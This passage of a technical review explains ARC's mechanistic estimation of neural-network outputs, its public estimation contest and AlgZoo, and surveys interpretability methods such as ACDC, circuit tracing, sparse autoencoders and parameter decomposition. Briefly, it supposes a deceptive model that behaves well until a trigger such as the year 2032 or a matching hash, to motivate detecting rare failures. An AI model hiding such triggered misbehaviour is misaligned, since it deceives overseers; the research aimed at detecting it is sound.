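That condition matters because finished weights may not reveal enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If somebody scrambled a network in this way, analyzing the weights would be hopeless, but an observer who had watched the training could still know what the network had learned. Luck can cause the same problem. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. The winner's weights may contain nothing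 that explains its high average, but someone who saw the selection would expect it. The estimator has to accept what the explanation says about this, since it doesn't have time to check. Because of the condition, the conjecture also doesn't cover a downloaded model whose training history is missing.

Even with the condition, Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies.

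The intuition for the conjecture is that a mechanistic method can choose what to check, while sampling picks inputs at random. Consider a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument estimates its average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, which about 10,000 samples would reveal. If the difference arises because several gates reuse the same inputs, the explanation can include this fact. Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first ten bits and just happen to be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings, with no deeper reason to find. The explanation can then specify those ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 settings.

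If the estimator has time to check only 512 settings, it counts half of the others as giving 1. For a random pattern of outputs, its expected squared error would be about a quarter of the error from 512 random samples, a modest gain. Because of cases like this, the conjecture is only that a method can match sampling. ARC expects a method that matches sampling everywhere to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

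ARC's evidence for the conjecture is mainly examples where it appears to hold, the lack of a compelling counterexample, and more philosophical arguments like the one above. The examples include estimating how much of a sphere satisfies a set of random linear constraints and estimating how often a random logical formula is true. The randomness in these problems comes from a known distribution, so no explanation is needed.

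### Carrying a distribution through the layers

Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of layers of neurons. Each network has *L* hidden layers of *n* neurons. Its weights are random, with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*, as they would be at the start of training, and its inputs are independent standard normal variables. Their algorithm takes the weights of a particular network and estimates its average output without running it on any input.

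The method is cumulant propagation, which extends the mean and covariance propagation that ARC described in 2022. The simplest version tracks the mean of every neuron and one overall variance. In a wide network of ReLU neurons, it works roughly as follows:

1. Each neuron in the first layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and a variance of about 2. After the ReLU, the mean is about 0.56 and the variance about 0.68.
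2. Take a second-layer neuron whose incoming weights happen to add up to 1. The mean of its input is about 0.56 × 1 = 0.56, and the variance is about 2 × 0.68 = 1.36.
3. Treat that input as normally distributed. Its average after the ReLU is then about 0.80. Passing only the mean through the ReLU would give 0.56, so the variance makes a large difference.
4. Do the same for the other neurons, then continue layer by layer to the output.

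More accurate versions use cumulants to track more of the distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant describes a relation among three neurons that is not captured by their covariances. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is 0, so the higher orders measure departures from normality. These departures are small in a wide random network because each neuron sums many small, weakly related contributions.

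In its original form, cumulant propagation does not match sampling on these networks. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√*n*, so the terms the method drops become negligible as the network gets wider. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, and neither does the error from approximating it the same way. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances and other relations of a neuron to itself more accurately. When the highest order they track is odd, they also keep a single number that summarizes the next order. With these two changes, the squared error falls as 1/*n*^*K*, where *K* here is the highest order of cumulant tracked, instead of staying roughly constant as the width grows. For *K* = 3, doubling the width divides the squared error by about eight.

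The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) says that ARC discovered these details only because it had refocused its research on outperforming sampling. This is good evidence that the standard helps guide research. The 2022 version looked reasonable, but comparing it with sampling exposed errors that a general list of desirable properties had not.

### Where it wins and where it fails

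For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes on the order of *n*²/ε² operations to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes on the order of *n*/ε², a factor of *n* fewer. The proof assumes that the neurons apply polynomial functions and that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*². It also ignores constant factors, which can be large, so the team tested the method on ReLU networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They compared its estimates with averages over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples.

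With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four, with some four-layer cases exceeding 100. With eight layers, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a more sophisticated way of choosing samples, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

The method does badly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)^*K*, and their experiments roughly fit this. By that formula, going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply the squared error for *K* = 3 by 8³ = 512, while sampling error doesn't grow with depth. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on networks of fixed width as the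 required accuracy increases.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method is often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize it for real hardware.

### Rare outputs

ARC wants to replace sampling because it is least useful for rare events. In his 2025 talk, Hilton argued that rare failures matter because a change in circumstances can make them common. For example, a deceptive model might behave well until it detects that the year is 2032.

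In 2024, ARC ran its first experiments on this problem, using small transformer language models with one to four layers. It compared two kinds of methods for estimating the probability of a rare output. One fitted a distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary samples and extrapolated it to the rare output. The other searched for inputs that would produce the output, then corrected the estimate to account for that search. Both beat naive sampling, but searching for inputs did better.

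A search can still fail in principle. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input matches a particular 40-bit code. Finding such an input could take about a trillion attempts. An estimator that treats the hash as random can estimate the probability of misbehavior as 2⁻⁴⁰ without finding such an input.

Cumulant propagation, the 2026 method, was more successful, though on random networks. To create rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeds 3. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, including the test, and the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities of about two in a million, its typical error was under 30%. A set of 5,695 samples would include such an event only about 1% of the time, so the sampling estimate would usually be 0, and otherwise about a hundred times too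 high. Cumulant propagation beat every alternative the team tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. Ordinary training adjusts a network according to its errors on sampled inputs, so it can't respond to a dangerous event that never appears in a sample. The new estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can minimize them directly. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the method's accuracy may have fallen once the smaller network was partly trained and its weights were no longer random.

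### A public contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on these results, with at least $100,000 in prizes in later rounds (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). Contestants receive random networks and a fixed budget of operations, and may use any method, including sampling. According to AIcrowd's contest description, the organizers expect the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

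So far, this expectation has held only for shallower networks, if at all. The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the leading entries appeared to combine third-order cumulant propagation with small trained networks that refined its estimates. Phase 1 used 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling.

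For Phase 2, the organizers chose 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width is 1/64, the same as for 4 layers of 256 neurons, where cumulant propagation had already done well. A win in Phase 2 would therefore be weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem of depth. Submissions close on October 17, 2026, and the winners are due in November.

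*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's review from August 2026, offers a possible explanation for the Phase 1 result. One entrant found that errors in the estimated means pass from each layer to the next almost undiminished, so they accumulate over 32 layers. The same entrant measured a 46-fold gain from third-order cumulants with 4 layers, but only a 1.3-fold gain with 32. The participant prepared the review with help from a language model. The highest-ranked entrants had published nothing, so the review can't show what the best methods were.

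Several published entries combined sampling with calculations from the weights. Suppose a quantity in a middle layer averages 0.52 across the samples, but a calculation from the weights gives 0.50. If that quantity tends to rise and fall with the output, the sampled estimate of the output is probably too high as well, and one can lower it accordingly. An entrant who did this reported a 2.39-fold improvement on networks that weren't used for tuning. Another team used a quick calculation to identify neurons that are almost always on or off, handled those directly, and used the samples only for the rest. Reasoning from the weights helped these entries, though it couldn't replace sampling.

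The contest also shows that a score captures only part of ARC's goal, because someone still has to judge whether an accurate method is the kind ARC wants. AIcrowd's grader alone decides the prizes for accuracy, but ARC awards a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea at its own discretion. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code optimized by language models.

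This would matter even more for a contest on trained networks, which at least two participants requested. ARC replied that such a contest is hard to design because entrants could use a lot of computation beforehand to train a program that predicts a network's average output from its weights. That program might beat sampling on similar networks, but it would also be a network nobody understands.

### From random networks to trained ones

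A random network performs no task and has no learned circuits, such as induction heads or curve detectors, for an interpretability researcher to discover. ARC's result shows that one can estimate the combined effect of many small, unpatterned interactions, at least in wide and fairly shallow networks. Compact proofs could bound this structureless noise only very loosely. The result provides no evidence that anyone can find learned structure automatically.

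ARC still thinks random networks are the right place to start. It compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each step of training as the inductive step. ARC's researchers argue that trained networks keep the messiness of random ones and add structure to it. Interpretability researchers often explain part of a behavior and then reach a point where many complicated things happen at once. Readers can't tell whether the explanation has captured the important part. If researchers could already account for the mess, they could concentrate on what training adds.

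This argument assumes that what remains of a trained network after someone has explained its main circuits resembles the randomness the network started with. In the discussion of the contest, one reader doubted this and expected the errors in trained networks to have exploitable structure of their own. If so, a method that works well on random networks might work poorly on that remainder.

ARC doesn't expect the present method to work on trained networks. Low-order cumulants are enough in a random network because the higher-order ones are small, but training can make particular higher-order relations important. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three and 175 million groups of four, so an estimator would need advice about which groups to track. This advice would need updating after every training step.

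One suggestion is that the advice could describe a more structured random distribution, from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. This description would include the learned pattern, and the method would treat the rest as noise, much as it does now. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network could begin by computing a scrambled function of its own weights. The estimator may then need a short description of the scrambled values, which a short description of the weights wouldn't provide.

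ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation can fail here because the trained weights may make high-order cumulants the largest. *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation that instead contains tables of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these tables while the network trains. The remaining problem is to combine them into an estimate quickly enough. In late 2025, ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for a method for more moderate sizes.

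Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fischer and colleagues that used covariance propagation, a simpler version of the method, to train small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. Means and covariances can therefore be enough to train a small classifier, but this result doesn't establish that they can match sampling on trained networks in general.

As of late September 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had announced no further results on trained networks since its May paper. Its later posts covered the contest, an overview of its research and more estimation problems involving random quantities. ARC has also tried the opposite approach, starting from trained networks small enough to study completely, but some of those remain unexplained.

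## Can complete explanations of trained networks be found?

In early 2026, ARC released the small trained networks it had studied as part of *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The collection is meant as a test for anyone who hopes to understand a network completely. ARC believes it more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but it failed to understand one with 432 parameters despite substantial effort.

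ARC thinks researchers who want full understanding have spent too much effort on partly understanding very complicated models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. For a network trained on a task, ARC now treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs. It evaluates an estimate either by comparing it with sampling or by surprise accounting, and it considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

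### A network with ten parameters

The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read the numbers one at a time. After each number, every neuron's new value is a weighted sum of that number and the neurons' previous values, or 0 if the sum is negative. The final values determine a score for each position.

The smallest of these has two neurons and reads two numbers, *x* and then *y*, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. After the network reads *x*, the neurons hold max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and the first minus the second is *x*. After it reads *y*, they hold max(0, *y* − *x*) and max(0, *x* − *y*). The network then gives the first position a score of *y* − *x* and the second a score of *x* − *y*, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

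The trained version has less tidy weights and makes a mistake on about 1 input in 13,000. ARC explains its accuracy by dividing the possible pairs (*x*, *y*) into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two scores has the form *ax* − *by*, with *a* and *b* positive. In four of the regions, it is enough to check which of *a* and *b* is larger. In the other two, the network is accurate only if *a* and *b* are nearly equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹. Mistakes therefore occur only in a thin sliver next to the line *x* = *y*, which covers about

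1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/13,000

of the inputs, very close to the measured error rate.

This took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision. The total surprise is about 40 bits. The signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size, account for 14 bits. The four comparisons add another 4 bits, and the two near-equalities add 11 each.

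ARC considers this a full understanding because training probably had to make those two pairs of coefficients nearly equal, so 40 bits is a plausible figure for the optimization. But that figure is a judgement, and the only firm upper limit is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each weight is stored in 32 bits.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region quickly becomes impractical, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With 16 neurons and ten steps, there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ on/off patterns, although many can't occur. An explanation that checked each region would contain far more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights.

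For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to treat several regions together. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network. The analysis also let ARC build a network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC turned to ordinary circuit analysis. Two neurons, numbered 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the others and together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one (or 0 if all were negative), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. On the sequence 3, 5, 4, they go through the following values:

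| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |

Three more neurons use these two. One approximates the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. The other two approximate a similar gap, but each leaves out one earlier number when taking the maximum. Such "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for this task. Leaving out the 3 or the 4 in the example doesn't change the maximum, but leaving out the 5 lowers it to 4, the second-largest number.

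ARC extended the idea into a handmade network with 22 neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and reaches 99% accuracy. This shows that the idea can solve the task, but not that the trained network works this way. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade version. The approximations also get worse for the more complicated neurons, and ARC has not accounted for the error. It has not adequately estimated the trained network's 95.3% accuracy from the weights.

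ARC therefore set the challenge of estimating this network's accuracy mechanistically and doing as well as sampling with the same computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds would be better but would take more computation.

Readers soon made progress on the description. One found a formula that accounted for 99.2% of the variation in four neurons' activations, though closer to 95% on some subsets. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. It didn't explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

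Another reader, Martin Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". He found that the network's accuracy rises to 100% if all but the two largest inputs are set to 0, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its mistakes. In his account, the neurons' joint state moves along a spiral over time, and its final angle indicates a position. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second largest.

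Someone replied to Keane, asking whether he could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy by deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once that is known, the network's calculation is linear and much easier to analyze. In the comments, neither reader has produced the estimate that ARC asked for.

ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so fully understanding the networks trained on them is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. A language model may find the second-largest number in a different way, so the explanation of the AlgZoo network might not apply to it. But a complete explanation of the language model would still have to cover the mechanism it does use, which sits among billions of other parameters.

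### Circuits found by pruning

Automated circuit discovery uses a program to do the first step of this analysis. ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts with a graph of the whole network. The user supplies prompts that show the behavior and altered prompts that don't. ACDC then works backward from the output, replacing the value on each component's incoming connections, one at a time, with the value from an altered prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. The connections that remain form the circuit.

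ACDC's best-known test was the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should complete the second year with a number above 32. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the circuit contained all five types of component they had identified.

In surprise accounting, picking out 68 connections from 32,000 takes about 700 bits if every set of that size is equally likely. This short list isn't yet an explanation, because it doesn't include the weights on those connections or any reason why they produce the right years, and ACDC doesn't determine what the components do. The result also covers only one sentence pattern, and a person had to choose the behavior in advance.

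ACDC also tended to miss components that work against a behavior, such as the heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit that suppress the correct name. Its results depended strongly on the threshold and the performance measure, and later methods haven't removed this dependence. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests ACDC and three other methods. Their results often change sharply when zero ablation replaces resampling, and sometimes when only the performance measure changes. If two reasonable tests produce different circuits for the same behavior, at least one circuit is incomplete or contains something unnecessary.

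### What circuit tracing leaves unexplained

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, replaces neurons with features that are easier to interpret. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a wide network that imitates all of a model's neuron layers with features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to every later one. For a particular prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the original model computed and add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the original. The features then affect one another linearly, so the researchers can calculate how much each contributed to the answer and draw the result as a graph.

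The error terms make the graph reproduce the model's output exactly, even if nobody understands the error. Without them, Anthropic's largest transcoder for an 18-layer model matched the model's most likely next token only about half the time. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they show that a head moved information between two tokens but not why it attended there.

When Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a graph took a person several hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Each graph covers only one prompt, so a general account of the model would have to combine a vast number of them.

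Researchers can check whether a graph is right only if they already know the answer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and chose the greater-than task because the circuit for it had already been described in detail and relies heavily on neuron layers. Most behaviors of a large model have no known circuit to compare against.

Sparse autoencoders leave a similar remainder. Some of their error is a linear function of the activations they are meant to reproduce, but the rest is nonlinear and hardly shrinks as the autoencoders get larger. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, summarizes two attempts to reduce this nonlinear error. Choosing the feature activations for each input by a better optimization helped only a little. Predicting the error from the autoencoder's output at an earlier layer helped more. IAIFI concludes that there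 is a fundamental limit to what sparse autoencoders can explain. The evidence supports this for current autoencoders, but the improvement from the second method shows that some of the remainder has structure that a different method could use.

### Training networks to have small circuits

Gao's team at OpenAI changed the networks instead. In November 2025, they reported training transformers with almost all weights fixed at 0, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

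The models were tested on 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible next tokens. A pruning procedure looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do each task to a fixed standard. Among models with similar overall performance, the circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can follow every step of the circuit, which consists of five channels of the residual stream, two neurons, and two channels of an attention head. One neuron detects quotation marks, and the other distinguishes double from single ones. The attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

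To validate a circuit, the team mean-ablated every component outside it. If the model still does the task, the circuit is sufficient. When they removed only the circuit, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit is also necessary.

Causal scrubbing would be a stricter test than mean ablation, which leaves everything inside the circuit alone and so tests which components matter but not what they do. To test the claim that a neuron carries only the type of quotation mark, causal scrubbing would swap its activations between strings that open with a double quote. This might reveal an unknown signal in the same neuron, which mean ablation would miss. Causal scrubbing should at least be computationally feasible for circuits this small, since there are few paths to scrub.

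OpenAI estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and it had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. These models were also much less capable than current commercial ones. OpenAI had preliminary results from linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changes in the sparse model produce corresponding changes in the dense one. Without such a link, the small circuits explain only networks trained to be explainable, so a developer who wants to understand an existing model would have to train a different one.

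### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on a network that already exists. It assumes that the weights are a sum of simpler sets of weights, each responsible for one mechanism:

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*_C.

The first version, from January 2025, searches for the parts by gradient descent with three requirements. The parts must add up to the network's weights. On any one input, a few of them should be enough to reproduce the output. Each part should also be simple, which roughly means using few directions in the network's activations. Together these requirements approximate a description length, the length needed to name and describe the parts used on each input.

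A version from later in 2025 breaks every weight matrix into rank-one pieces, meaning matrices whose rows are all multiples of one row. For each input, a small additional network assigns every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1. The training procedure then multiplies each piece by a random number between *g* and 1 and penalizes any change in the output. A piece can therefore have an importance of 0 only if removing all or part of it has no effect. A penalty on total importance, which causal scrubbing lacks, keeps the procedure from assigning high importance to every piece.

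These methods did well on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance. In one, a network represents five features in two dimensions. The first version recovered a separate part for each feature, but it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. The second version was more stable and worked on somewhat larger toy models.

Goodfire has since used parameter decomposition for a new kind of circuit analysis, which traces how the pieces interact in sequence to produce a network's output on particular inputs. Goodfire presents the pieces as a basis for further work and says much remains to be done before anyone understands how networks use their parameters. These results are weaker evidence than the toy results, because nobody has a list of a real model's true mechanisms to compare with the pieces.

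Surprise accounting also favors short descriptions, but for a different purpose. ARC wants an explanation that makes it unsurprising that the 432-parameter AlgZoo network is right 95.3% of the time. Even if a perfect decomposition of the network showed which pieces act on each sequence, one would still have to run the pieces on many sequences to find that accuracy. Parameter decomposition is meant to describe everything the network computes, whether or not it affects performance, and the parts it finds could later be used to build an estimate of the accuracy.

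### Scoring features by description length

A standard sparse autoencoder minimizes its reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features. This can produce too many narrow features. Suppose an activation represents one of eight shapes and one of eight colors, all equally likely. An autoencoder could have 16 features and use two at a time, or it could have 64 features, one for each combination, and use one at a time. The usual penalty favors 64 features because fewer are active at once.

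Counting bits removes that advantage. Naming one of 8 shapes and one of 8 colors takes 3 + 3 = 6 bits, and naming one of the 64 combinations also takes 6. The explanation with the larger list is then longer overall, because it has to include 64 features instead of 16.

Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed choosing autoencoders this way in 2024. The score is the number of bits needed to describe the active features plus the number needed to correct the reconstruction. They also wanted features that a person can understand separately and then add together. On images of handwritten digits, the best features by this score were substantial line segments. Whole memorized digits made the list of features too long, and tiny fragments required too many active features per image.

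This gives a principled way to choose the number of features, but the demonstration used images, not the activations of a large language model. It also counts different things than surprise accounting does. If an autoencoder compresses a layer well, it describes what the layer represents, but it doesn't explain how the weights produced those activations or what later layers do with them. Even a very good score would therefore leave the network's performance unexplained.

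### Measuring what is recovered in training compute

People often describe an autoencoder as recovering over 90% of a language model's loss. As with causal scrubbing's percentages, the figure depends on the baseline. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, the loss rises to 3 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces one layer's activations, and deleting those activations altogether raises it to 13. The recovered share is then

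(13 − 3) / (13 − 2) ≈ 91%.

But a language model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2. A more demanding measure asks how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model that performs as well as the explained one, as a share of what the original took. If loss falls in proportion to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the training compute, a loss of 3 instead of 2 corresponds to

(2/3)²⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

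or 0.03% of the original compute. The same autoencoder therefore scores 91% on one scale and almost nothing on the other. The exponent is close to an early estimate for language models, but the losses here are only an example.

OpenAI reported in 2024 that passing GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features reduced its performance to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. The autoencoder computed each feature's exact strength from the original activations, so this result doesn't depend on anyone knowing what the features mean.

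Written explanations do much worse. A commenter on ARC's 2024 overview estimated that human-written explanations recover "approximately 0% of training compute", whether they describe features from sparse autoencoders or from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. Measuring this directly would require predicting the features' activations from the written descriptions alone, putting the predictions into the model, and testing how well it performs. The commenter gave no such calculation.

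One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate from 2023, doubted that the field was close to success because its work explained so little of models' performance.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran an experiment much like the one the estimate requires. They replaced one neuron layer of a language model with a transcoder and had an automated pipeline write a simple explanation of each of the transcoder's neurons. Another language model then read each explanation and the surrounding text and predicted how active the neuron would be. When these predictions replaced the real activations, the original model's loss rose about as much as when the transcoder's output was set to 0, which amounts to deleting the layer.

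Some of that failure may come from the predictions instead of the explanations. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and 50 are active on a given token. If the predictor wrongly predicts that 1% of the others are active, it adds about 100 false activations to the 50 real ones. Either better explanations or a better predictor would reduce these errors. The experiment also used short, automatically written descriptions. A careful person might write better ones for a few neurons, but not for every neuron in a large model.

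A score near 0% means that a model rebuilt from the descriptions would perform like one that has barely been trained, so the descriptions leave out nearly everything that makes a large model better than a tiny one. They may still be true, and they can be useful for a particular purpose, such as noticing that a model recognizes a test.

How much has to be recovered depends on that purpose. One researcher suggested that an audit for deception might need only the circuits involved in deception, perhaps 0.0001% of the network, whereas methods that hold up when developers train against them might need nearly all of it. Auditors would still have to find the right circuits, though. Even an explanation that accounts for 99.9% of a model's training loss could miss a rare and dangerous behavior that hardly affects the loss.

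### Two readings of the gaps

These results could mean that trained networks have no short explanations. The 432-parameter network is small enough to print on one page, and several capable people have studied it without explaining its accuracy. Keane found that almost every ablation badly damaged its performance, so an explanation can leave out little of the network. OpenAI's results also fit this view, since networks with small circuits needed far more computation to reach the same ability. Perhaps ordinary training packs many mechanisms into the same weights because this is efficient, and any complete explanation has to separate them.

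However, whether an explanation is short depends on what it is compared with. Under surprise accounting, an explanation of a large model can take as many bits as the optimization that produced the model, which may be an enormous number. In another discussion, a skeptic said that a ten-terabyte model might need a manual of about ten terabytes. An advocate of interpretability accepted this and expected AI systems to do most of the reading. An explanation that long would disappoint anyone who hoped to understand the model personally, but ARC would accept it.

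The other reading is that human-readable explanations are the wrong target. The two results on language models give this some support. Unlabeled features preserved performance equivalent to a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, while in the other experiment written labels preserved almost nothing of a single layer. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but most of the loss seems to come from turning features into words. ARC's goal avoids that step, and *AlgZoo* calls the approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

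AlgZoo also shows that dropping the requirement for a human-readable explanation isn't enough. ARC would have accepted an unreadable calculation of the 95.3% figure, as long as it was derived from the weights and competitive with sampling, and it still has none. The formulas for individual neurons are clear and mostly accurate, but ARC lacks a way to combine them, including their errors, into one number.

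A program might find complete explanations better than a person could. Christiano's argument that explanations should be findable is about a search that runs alongside training and uses as much computation as training does. ARC's analysts and the readers who took up the challenge worked by hand from finished weights, so their failures are only weak evidence against such a search. ARC expects that explaining the 432-parameter network will require combining feature analysis with the region-by-region method it used on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm will do most of this. It would consider success a major research breakthrough.
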